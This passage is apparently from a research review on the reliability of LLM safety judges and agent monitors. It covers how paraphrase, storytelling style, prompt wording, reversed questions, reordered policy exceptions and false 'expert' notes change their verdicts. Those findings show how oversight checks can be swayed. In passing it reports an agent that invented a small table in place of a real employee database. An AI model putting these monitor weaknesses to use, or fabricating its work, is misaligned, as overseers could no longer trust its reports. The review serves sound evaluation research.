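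The higher figures count a whole set of paraphrases as changed if even one flips the verdict, so they are higher than the rate at which a single paraphrase flips it. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, about 40% of sets would contain a flip (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. The same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote and checked them. In a separate test on sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent met the researchers' threshold for similarity, though a stricter confidence setting raised this share. One paraphrase changed "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, which may be reasonable because, under the new wording, authorised people can enter.

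One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. This is much harder to defend than the previous example, because both replies are plain refusals.

Stronger styles caused more false alarms. The researchers rewrote replies in the style of Shakespeare, a pirate, a legal document or an overdramatic speaker. Of the replies that a guard had confidently rated safe, between 6% and 49% had at least one rewritten version that it rated unsafe. The stories in Eiras and colleagues' study mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe", so unusual styles do not always shift verdicts in the same direction.

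Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested paraphrase and translation. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, then wrote ten variations of each answer. The researchers also translated these answers, along with 56 answers to requests about violence and similar harms, into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. Six judges decided whether each version was safe and answered five other questions about it.

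Raw agreement was often high, but it could be misleading. Across the English variations, GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts matched 98.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance agreement, ranks them the other way round, at 0.13 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.65 for Claude. The reason is that GPT-4o-mini called almost everything safe. If u is the share of "unsafe" verdicts, the chance that another version of the same answer is also called unsafe is approximately

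chance of a second "unsafe" verdict = u + alpha × (1 − u).

The agreement figures imply that u was about 0.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 68% for Claude. When GPT-4o-mini called one version unsafe, it would have called another version unsafe about 14% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude. Although GPT-4o-mini's verdicts rarely changed, its few unsafe verdicts depended heavily on the wording.

In the translation test, the judges' safety verdicts on violence and similar harms matched 85% to 97% of the time, with alpha between 0.37 and 0.80. In an example from the advice group, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

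This experiment cannot show how much of the disagreement is error. Some variations made the advice more confident, and others made it more cautious. A financial recommendation may be less safe when it sounds certain, so a different verdict could be correct. The researchers did not have people check all the variations or translations thoroughly. They also ran the judges at default temperature and report no repeat runs on identical text, so the disagreement includes an unknown amount of noise.

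### What a change of style does to a reported rate

Even a moderate change in error rates can distort a benchmark's harmful-response rate. The HarmBench classifier in Eiras and colleagues' study provides a worked example, because exactly half the replies were harmful. On the original replies, it would report

0.5 × (1 − 0.12) + 0.5 × 0.22 = 55%.

When it reads the same replies as stories, it would report

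0.5 × (1 − 0.36) + 0.5 × 0.14 = 39%.

The true rate is 50% in both cases. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can try to recover it by rearranging the formula:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, first published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the original replies, it gives (0.55 − 0.22)/0.66 = 50%, which is correct. But suppose the developer measured the error rates on ordinary replies and then applied them to a model that writes stories. The result is

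(0.39 − 0.22)/0.66 = 26%.

The correction has moved the estimate further from the truth because the formula treats the whole 16-point fall in the reported rate as a fall in harm, then divides it by 0.66, producing a 24-point error. Using the error rates for stories would have given the right answer, (0.39 − 0.14)/0.50 = 50%.

Correcting with the wrong error rates does not always make the estimate worse. For Llama Guard 3, which changed much less, the same procedure moves the estimate for stories from 58% to 55%. The risk is greatest when the style changes the judge's errors a lot and the judge is weak, because a weak judge makes the correction's denominator small, which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

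*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this type of correction and shows that it remains unbiased when the true rate changes. That result assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but a change of style can alter them.

Comparing two models is even riskier. Suppose Model A writes plainly and 40% of its replies are harmful, while Model B writes stories and 50% of its replies are harmful. With the error rates above, the judge would report 48% for A and 39% for B, so the more harmful model would look safer. Correcting both figures with the error rates for plain replies would give 40% and 26%, which widens the false gap.

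Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data, on biology questions rather than safety. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The shared rates didn't fit both models because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler used the same formula with separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which includes the true difference but is too wide to show which model is better.

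### Comparing models that write differently

A safety benchmark usually applies one judge to many models, whose replies differ in tone and layout. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges are equally accurate on replies from different models. It used 6,642 human labels on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. On replies to direct harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma model. The sample was balanced so that half the replies were harmful, and guessing would therefore score 50%.

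With such a sample, the denominator in the correction formula is 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.16 for Gemma and −0.10 for Llama. When the denominator is negative, a higher reported rate would produce a lower estimate of harm. An error rate measured on Gemma's replies would be useless for correcting the rate reported for Llama's.

These accuracies are unusually low partly because of how the researchers chose the replies. To save labelling costs, they included only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had classified as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept many safe replies that StrongREJECT had misclassified. The results therefore do not show that safety judges perform at chance on ordinary replies. The filter may also have selected different kinds of replies from each model.

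The 13-point gap is also uncertain. The researchers labelled at least 105 replies for each combination of model and prompting method before balancing the sample. If each accuracy came from about 100 replies, the gap would have a standard error of about 7 points and be borderline statistically significant. Across the whole study, accuracy also varied with topic and prompting method, and replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

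The study does not isolate style as the cause. A small model may write less coherent replies or comply only partly with a request, and either could make its replies harder to classify. An experiment could separate these causes by rewriting each model's replies in the other models' styles and having people check the labels again.

Zhou and colleagues directly tested whether adding text to replies changed how judges ranked models by safety. The replies came from four models, and the judges disagreed about which was safest even without the added text. The added text changed the order in some cases, but the language model judges rated 93% to 100% of each model's replies unsafe, so tiny differences decided the order. For six of the seven language model judges, drawing a new random sample from the same replies changed which model looked safest 15% to 61% of the time. The researchers therefore could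 not attribute the reordering to tone, and they say a proper test would need models whose rates of unsafe verdicts are further apart.

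## Does the wording of the judge's instructions change the verdict?

A developer can change the harmful-response rate by rewording the judge's instructions, without altering any of the tested model's replies. Researchers have found that judges make errors both when the instructions are reworded to mean the same thing and when the rule itself changes.

### Twelve prompts with one definition of harm

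Zhang (2026) wrote twelve judge prompts for *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour the user asked about. Half told the judge to split a reply into claims and check each one, and half asked for a single overall assessment. Within each half, three prompts began by describing the judge as an experienced safety expert and three did not, which made four conditions with three wordings each. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used every prompt to assess six models' replies to the 400 requests in HarmBench.

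The table shows each model's lowest and highest harmful-response rates across the twelve prompts. The last column gives the largest gap between wordings within one condition.

| Tested model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Largest gap within one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
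| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

Most of the spread came from rewording the instructions within a condition. By comparison, asking for an overall assessment instead of a claim-by-claim check raised the average rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and leaving out the expert description raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%. The contrast is a little unfair because it compares the largest gap among three wordings with an average difference between conditions.

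It is unclear which words made the difference. The third wording gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four conditions. Zhang points to the expert descriptions, which call the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" in the third wording. But the third wording had a similar effect in conditions without an expert description. In one of these, DeepSeek V3's rate was 17.8% when the judge was told to "perform claim-level analysis" and 35.1% when it was told to "decompose and evaluate" replies at the claim level. Something else in the third wording may have made the judge stricter.

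Noise is an unlikely explanation, although Zhang ran each prompt only once. If 5% of 400 verdicts flipped at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the rate would typically move by about 1 point. The judge's answer was unreadable in 4.6% of cases, but this share was similar for every prompt.

Most of the effect came from copyright requests, whose harm rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all because the judge found no harm there under any prompt. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so a 39.6-point change in their rate moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. Averaged over the six models, the strictest and most lenient prompts were 11.9 points apart, so copyright seems to account for about four fifths of the gap. This share is rough because the published figures by category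 imply an average rate of 9.4%, while the figures by model imply 12.2%.

Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about the copyright replies, for instance when a model paraphrases a protected text. The definition of harm may also be part of the problem. "Actionable information" fits instructions for making a weapon, but it does not settle whether a page of song lyrics is harmful. When the definition leaves the answer unclear, small differences in wording can affect the verdict more. No humans labelled the replies, so the experiment cannot show whether 13.3%, 37.5% or some other figure is right for DeepSeek V3.

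The ranking of the models changed less than their rates. On average, switching from one prompt to another changed the order of about one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under every prompt, but the order in the middle was less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the judge, looked safer than GLM-5 under nine prompts, less safe under two and equally safe under one. Zhang reports that this pair's order reversed in 83.6% of random resamples of the requests. That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a resample counts as a reversal if any two of the twelve prompts order the pair differently.

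A second analysis used three judge models but could not separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. GLM-5 produced the highest average rate, at 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. However, GLM-5 was given all the third wordings, which had also raised the rates when Sonnet was the only judge.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 120 judge designs on each of two rating tasks, sentiment and toxicity. The choice of model mattered most, and the level of detail in the prompt mattered least, moving ratings by 0.10 points on average. This is compatible with the earlier result. Adding detail to a prompt is a different change from rewording it, and a small shift in a rating would change a yes-or-no verdict only on items near the cut-off.

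### "Is this toxic?" and "Is this non-toxic?"

Two paraphrases of a question may differ slightly in meaning, so different answers to them are not necessarily a mistake, as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out. Reversing the question largely avoids this problem, because if a judge gives the same answer to "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?", the two answers contradict each other.

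Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges such pairs of questions on four tasks. The judges decided whether texts were toxic, answers were truthful, sentences were grammatical, and replies to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) gave usable guidance towards a forbidden goal. The table shows how often eight of the judges contradicted themselves. The last column shows how far their overall share of "yes" answers was above or below the 50% that a consistent judge would give.

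| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Lean towards "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | −0.6 |
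| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | −1.4 |

Averaged over the judges, contradictions were most common on jailbreaks, the task closest to a safety benchmark. Larger models were usually more consistent, with exceptions such as Qwen 2.5 14B on toxicity. Noise explains little of the result for GPT-5-mini. Its answers varied on 0.8% of examples over three identical runs, but contradicted each other on 5.7% of reversed pairs, averaged over the tasks.

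All four OpenAI judges leaned towards "no" and all four Llama judges towards "yes", although the lean of the smallest Llama model was too small to distinguish from chance. The Qwen models were split. The leans look tiny because consistent pairs always contain one "yes" and one "no", so only contradictions can move the total:

lean = (share of pairs answered "yes" twice − share answered "no" twice) / 2.

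GPT-5 contradicted itself on about 4.7% of all pairs when tasks are weighted by size. Its lean of −1.4 points implies that it answered "no" to both questions on about 3.7% of pairs and "yes" to both on about 1.0%.

The formula also shows how much reversing the question changes a benchmark result. Suppose a developer first counts the "yes" answers to "Is this toxic?" and then the "no" answers to "Is this non-toxic?". The two toxicity rates differ by twice the lean on that task. Reversing the question would move the reported rate by an average of about 3 points for GPT-5, 5 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 36 points for Qwen 2.5 3B across the four tasks. The effect resembles an old survey result in which people refused to "allow" speeches that they would not "forbid", but the direction of the shift depends on the model.

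Reading the judge's explanation would not always reveal the problem, because contradictory verdicts can each come with an explanation that is plausible by itself. In one jailbreak case, the reply described a video game that glorified violence against civilians. Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the reply gave concrete guidance, and it answered "yes" and listed specific design elements. When they asked whether the reply avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 also answered "yes", saying the description was generic.

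### Ordinary rewording and 25 judges

Developers seldom reverse a question, but they often reword one slightly. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested such rewording on 25 judges, using 880 items from tasks unrelated to safety. For example, one prompt asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". Each judge saw each item twice under each of two wordings, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement that occurred even when the wording stayed the same.

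Rewording the instructions reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The reduction was 5.7 points for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two replies and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. The five-point scale explains much of the difference. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the coherence ratings into "high" and "low", the reduction shrank to 7.4 points. A safety judge that scores severity from 1 to 5 may therefore be much more sensitive to wording than one that answers "safe" or "unsafe".

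For a yes-or-no question, the expected loss of agreement equals the corrected flip rate described earlier. A loss of 5.7 points is therefore as large as if the verdict had switched from a certain "yes" to a certain "no" on 5.7% of items.

The loss varied widely between judges. On factual statements, Gemma 4 31B lost 1.2 points and Llama 3 8B lost 11.4. Size made little difference within the Qwen3 family, where the 14B model lost 4.2 points and the 32B model lost 4.4.

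The way a developer runs the judge also matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through ordinary requests and then through agent software that sent 50 items at a time. When it judged coherence, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of rewording, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, although the judge had become less reliable on both measures.

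An earlier version of the study had two design errors that distorted its results. It always put the correct answer first in comparisons, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfectly stable. One prompt also reversed the meaning of "yes", which made every judge look inconsistent. The researchers withdrew that version, along with its claim, based on three models from one company, that the task matters more than the judge.

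The new version still has two weaknesses. No one outside the team has checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing, and none of the 25 judges is an OpenAI model. Models from the same company also tend to behave similarly. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show that the loss exceeded 2 points, their threshold for practical importance, only for coherence and facts.

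### Moving an exception within a safety policy

The study by Weng and colleagues comes closest to safety monitoring. Their judges read records of agents' actions together with a written policy of six rules, one of which forbids consequential actions that the user did not verify. The study tested three kinds of rewrite that human annotators judged to preserve the policy's meaning: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. The table shows the excess flip rate for each, after subtracting the judge's noise.

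| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Moving exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, at 9.1% (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 14.6%), and on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one case, an agent reposted copyrighted public-health material, and human annotators labelled this safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged it safe under the original policy and under the rewrite that changed sentence structure. Under the other two rewrites, it judged the action unsafe because the agent had not checked that it was authorised to reuse the material.

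Some of these rewrites may have given the judge a slightly different rule. In the paper's example, the original policy forbids sharing private information without verified authorisation. The rewrite that puts the exception first explicitly states that sharing is acceptable once someone has verified the authorisation, which the original only implies. Weng and colleagues accept that this order may make authorisation more prominent, but argue that a judge should apply the whole policy whatever its order. That is a fair standard for a monitor, since a policy's author is unlikely to expect the position of an exception to matter.

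GPT-5.6-Sol, the only frontier model in the study, showed no excess flips. However, its 6.3% noise floor makes a small effect hard to detect, and the excess flip rate can miss a shift on items where the judge was already undecided. A result from one model also cannot show that more capable judges are generally less sensitive to wording.

The results depend on the policy as well as the judge. Under a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate of the four cheaper judges to the largest, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell to 0.5%. Developers therefore can't assume that the most stable judge in a published table will be stable under another policy.

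Adding a version number and review notes to the policy changed 21 of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts (10.5%), even though the additions had no bearing on the rules. Of those 21 changes, 16 went from safe to unsafe. Some of the changes were noise, but noise alone would not explain why most went in one direction.

### What the Policy Invariance Score measures

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and forms part of a proposed "Judge Card" for reporting a judge's reliability. The score has three components:

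- E is the excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero.
- D is the share of changed verdicts that go from unsafe to safe when a lenient policy replaces a strict one.
- U is the share of all flips that occur on clear cases after equivalent rewrites.

A case is clear if the benchmark gives it the same human label under a strict and a lenient standard. The score is

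score = 1 − 5 × [0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × U],

or zero if the result is negative. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, GPT-5.6-Sol 0.54, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.47 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.28. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how the researchers counted its unreadable answers.

GPT-5.6-Sol oddly scored below GPT-5.4-mini despite having no excess flips. Its entire deduction comes from U, which was 31% (1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.54). But U is a share of flips rather than of verdicts, and it isn't adjusted for noise. In GPT-5.6-Sol's test, two thirds of the cases labelled clear or ambiguous were clear, and three of the five types of policy rewrite counted as equivalent. Noise spread evenly over all comparisons would therefore give U = 2/3 × 3/5 = 40%. GPT-5.6-Sol's 31% is below that, so it is not evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

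The problem is worse for a very stable judge. If only one verdict flipped in hundreds of comparisons, and that flip was on a clear case after an equivalent rewrite, U would be 100% and the score would be zero. The researchers say the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is, and they tried 2,000 random sets of weights to check the ranking. But changing the weights cannot fix this problem, because U does not measure how many flips occurred.

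The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is more informative. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash on readable answers. The four judges look far more alike on this measure than on the score, but all of them still changed some verdicts that should have been easy.

The score is also unstable. When Weng and colleagues collected new verdicts with the same policy, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.28 ("unreliable" on the researchers' scale) to 0.48 ("fragile"), possibly because the provider had updated the model. Under the second policy it scored 0.66 ("moderate").

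### Can judges follow a rule they were not trained on?

When Weng and colleagues switched from a strict to a lenient policy, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, which they take as evidence that judges read the policy. No equivalent rewrite had an excess flip rate above 10.4%, so their conclusion that judges react to these rewrites with "comparable strength" overstates the problem. The comparison is more accurate for small changes to the rule. For Claude Haiku 4.5, weakening "must not" to "should avoid" had an excess flip rate of 4.9%, less than the 6.4% for an equivalent rewrite that moved exceptions.

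A verdict that changes in the right direction can also be wrong. On clear cases, where the human label was the same under both standards, the switch still changed 30% to 68% of the four cheaper judges' verdicts. Only one verdict in each changed pair can match the label. Some of those changes may be right, because the researchers wrote their own strict and lenient policies, which may differ from the benchmark's standards. But the score's second component gives credit for all of them.

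Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They gave 13 judges two unusual policies for classifying users' requests. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. On a set of 779 requests in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5% on average. Even if every change was correct, about one verdict in ten still followed the old rule.

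Removing the policy changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02. The judges had apparently learned a similar definition of safety in training. A developer who tested a judge only under a conventional policy could easily conclude that it was following the written rules.

Alloula and colleagues also tried an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, and most judges applied it perfectly, so misunderstanding is not the main cause. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, got 15% to 45% of verdicts wrong when the requests were harmful in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport. In another test, the researchers kept the two unusual policies but removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort requests into class 1 or class 2. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts, although still fewer than they should have. The words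 "safe" and "unsafe" seem to trigger a learned standard that competes with the written one.

New facts had a similarly limited effect. The researchers collected 194 requests with slang or references to events from after July 2024 and gave the judges short explanations of the unfamiliar terms. This raised the average F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual requests did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret them. Verdicts changed most often on requests with rare words, which suggests that new information affects verdicts mainly when the subject is unfamiliar to the judges.

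The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Weng and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed and in which direction, while Alloula and colleagues also knew how many should have changed. The instructions differed too. The lenient policy told judges to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases and the strict one told them to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, so a judge could follow either by becoming less or more severe overall. To follow an instruction to allow self-harm but not sexual content, a judge has to change what it counts as unsafe for particular subjects.

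This explanation is incomplete, because the policy that made every sensitive subject unsafe also made the standard stricter in general, and judges still changed too few verdicts. Judges may lean more strongly one way on a neutral question about self-harm than on whether an agent had permission to share a file. If so, a policy would affect verdicts on agents more than verdicts on familiar kinds of harmful text. To test this, researchers could give the same judges both kinds of policy change on both kinds of material, and have people relabel every item under each policy.

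## Do notes, examples and earlier verdicts sway the judge?

Besides the transcript and the policy, a judge's prompt often contains an earlier opinion of the case. A cheaper model may have screened the transcript and labelled it a likely violation, or a reviewer may have left a comment. When software sends rejected work back for revision, it may copy the old score into the judge's next prompt. Engineers also add worked examples to show how they want the policy applied. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that models scanning code for security holes routinely receive commit messages and the results of earlier scans.

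Notes, examples and earlier verdicts, unlike a blank line or a synonym, can give the judge a good reason to change its verdict. For example, a reviewer who knows the system might write that the deleted backup folder was the only copy. The clearest experiments therefore use cases with a known answer, so that researchers can check whether a changed verdict is right.

### A false note about a finished job

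Some judges have tools for running code, querying a database or opening the files an agent left behind, so they can check a reviewer's claims themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these tools protect them from being misled by false claims. Four judges assessed about 980 agent runs from five datasets, which cover file organisation, databases, web research, command-line work and software bugs. Each dataset has a fixed check for whether the agent succeeded.

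Each judge assessed every run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a one-sentence note to the judge's instructions and repeated the three assessments. The note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and determined "with confidence" that the agent had met all the requirements, or had left some unmet. The researchers always chose the version that contradicted the judge's original verdict, so the note was false whenever that verdict had been right. The table's percentages for changed verdicts combine the published counts for the five datasets.

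| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes, but it also lost the largest share of its correct verdicts when notes were added. Brown and colleagues round that share to "up to 40%". For individual pairs of judge and dataset, the share ranged from 3% (Sonnet 4.6 on software bugs) to 77% (Qwen3 on databases, where 36 of 47 correct verdicts changed).

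Every judge followed the note more often when it was true, which suggests that the evidence still had some influence. But the judges' wrong verdicts probably included more close calls, which are easier to change.

The researchers do not report a second set of runs without the note, so these rates include an unknown amount of noise. They also tested a weaker note, whose writer admitted to having "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent "might not" have finished. It overturned 8% of correct verdicts, while the expert's note overturned 26% in the same test. Noise would affect both figures, so it cannot explain the 18-point gap.

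All five datasets test whether the agent completed its task, not whether it acted safely. An agent that freed disk space by deleting the user's backups might pass such a test. The experiment shows that a false note can sway even a judge that has tools, but this could happen more or less often with safety verdicts.

### What makes a note persuasive

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine types of error, depending on the dataset. The judge marked the types it found, first without a note and then with one that mentioned every type on the list. The table shows the percentage of initially unmarked types that the judge added with the note, averaged over three datasets. For example, if it marked 2 of 7 types without the note and 5 with it, it added 3 of the remaining 5, or 60%.

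| Feature of the note | Share of the remaining error types that the judge added |
|---|---|
| Assertion | States that the run has the errors: 65%. States that a screen flagged them and someone should verify them: 22% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert: 80%. Reviewer: 69%. No source: 62%. Automated checker: 54%. Another language model: 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely": 62%. "Likely": 41%. "Appearing to": 35%. "Possibly": 22% |
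| Placement | System prompt: 77%. User message at the end: 66%. One assistant turn at the end: 43%. Twenty-five assistant turns: 42% |

A note that stated errors as fact shifted the judge's verdicts about three times as far as a note that asked it to check for the same errors. Attributing the note to an automated checker had less effect than naming no source, and repeating it 25 times inside the transcript had no more effect than including it there once. These figures measure how far the verdicts shifted, not whether they were wrong, because nobody had established which errors each run contained. They also come from only one judge.

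A note falsely claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one falsely claiming success on four of the five datasets: 61% against 34% on databases, 50% against 18% on files, 53% against 14% on web research, and 28% against 5% on command-line work. On the fifth, software bugs, it overturned fewer, 21% against 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the passing tests in those transcripts made a claim of failure harder to accept, or that the judges had seen this well-known benchmark in training.

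In a study closer to safety, *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found the opposite pattern. They asked models whether C and C++ functions were safe or vulnerable and added notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations.

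The form of the claims may explain the difference. Liu and Gao's false alarms named a particular line, so a model that looked there would find the check. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of these alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to verify each claim separately, it refuted both kinds about equally well (79% and 76%), so the main problem was that it did not look unless asked. Brown and colleagues' note stated that "some" requirements were unmet without saying which. Looking in one place cannot refute that, and a judge that searches long enough will usually find something debatable. A safety team therefore cannot assume that a misleading note will only cause false alarms, or only hide dangerous actions.

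### Reaching the right conclusion, then deferring

In one of Brown and colleagues' cases, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, checked several records and passed the run with 99% confidence. With an expert's note marking the run as a failure, the judge made the same checks and wrote that the migration appeared to have succeeded, but it deferred to the expert and failed the run with 70% confidence.

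The researchers call this over-trust. To see how common it was, three language models compared each judge's runs with and without the note and assigned every harmful change to one of three causes. Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of harmful changes by the two Claude judges. The open-weight judges made more mistakes of the other two kinds:

- **Fabrication.** A judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the run because it supposed that the real test would look in a different folder.
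- **Under-investigation.** An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but invented a table of 12 and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. After a note claiming success, it never queried those tables and gave 95%.

Human annotators mostly confirmed the role of over-trust. Three annotators classified 97 harmful changes by majority vote, without seeing the models' answers. They attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to fabrication. The models' answers matched theirs in 74% of cases, but the models attributed 26 cases to fabrication, compared with the annotators' 9.

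Some cases of over-trust are less clear than the database migration. In one, an agent called a museum's erhu a "huqin", the name of the wider family of instruments. The judge passed this answer in two of three runs without the note and failed it in all three with the note. Although the evidence was the same, a careful person could also have changed their mind after reading the note.

Longer investigations did not reliably help. In runs with more steps, the Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often, while the open-weight judges changed them less often. The judges chose how long to continue, so the Claude judges may have spent longest on the hardest cases.

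### Earlier scores and labels

A note can affect a verdict without arguing for anything. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three prompts, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring rules. The revision prompt added that the text was a revision. The prior-score prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the threshold.

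Comparing the plain and revision prompts isolates the effect of calling the text a revision. Comparing the plain and prior-score prompts gives the total effect of the added information. Comparing the revision and prior-score prompts does not isolate the effect of the score, because the attempt number and layout also differ.

Overall, seven of the eight models gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which reduced their acceptance rates by 22 and 14 percentage points. Two Llama models' scores barely changed. In a closer test on one text, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and about 4.36 with the prior-score prompt. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made little difference. For this text, GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted more to the presence of a failing score than to its value. Every earlier score was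 below the threshold, so the study cannot show whether a high one would have made the judges more lenient.

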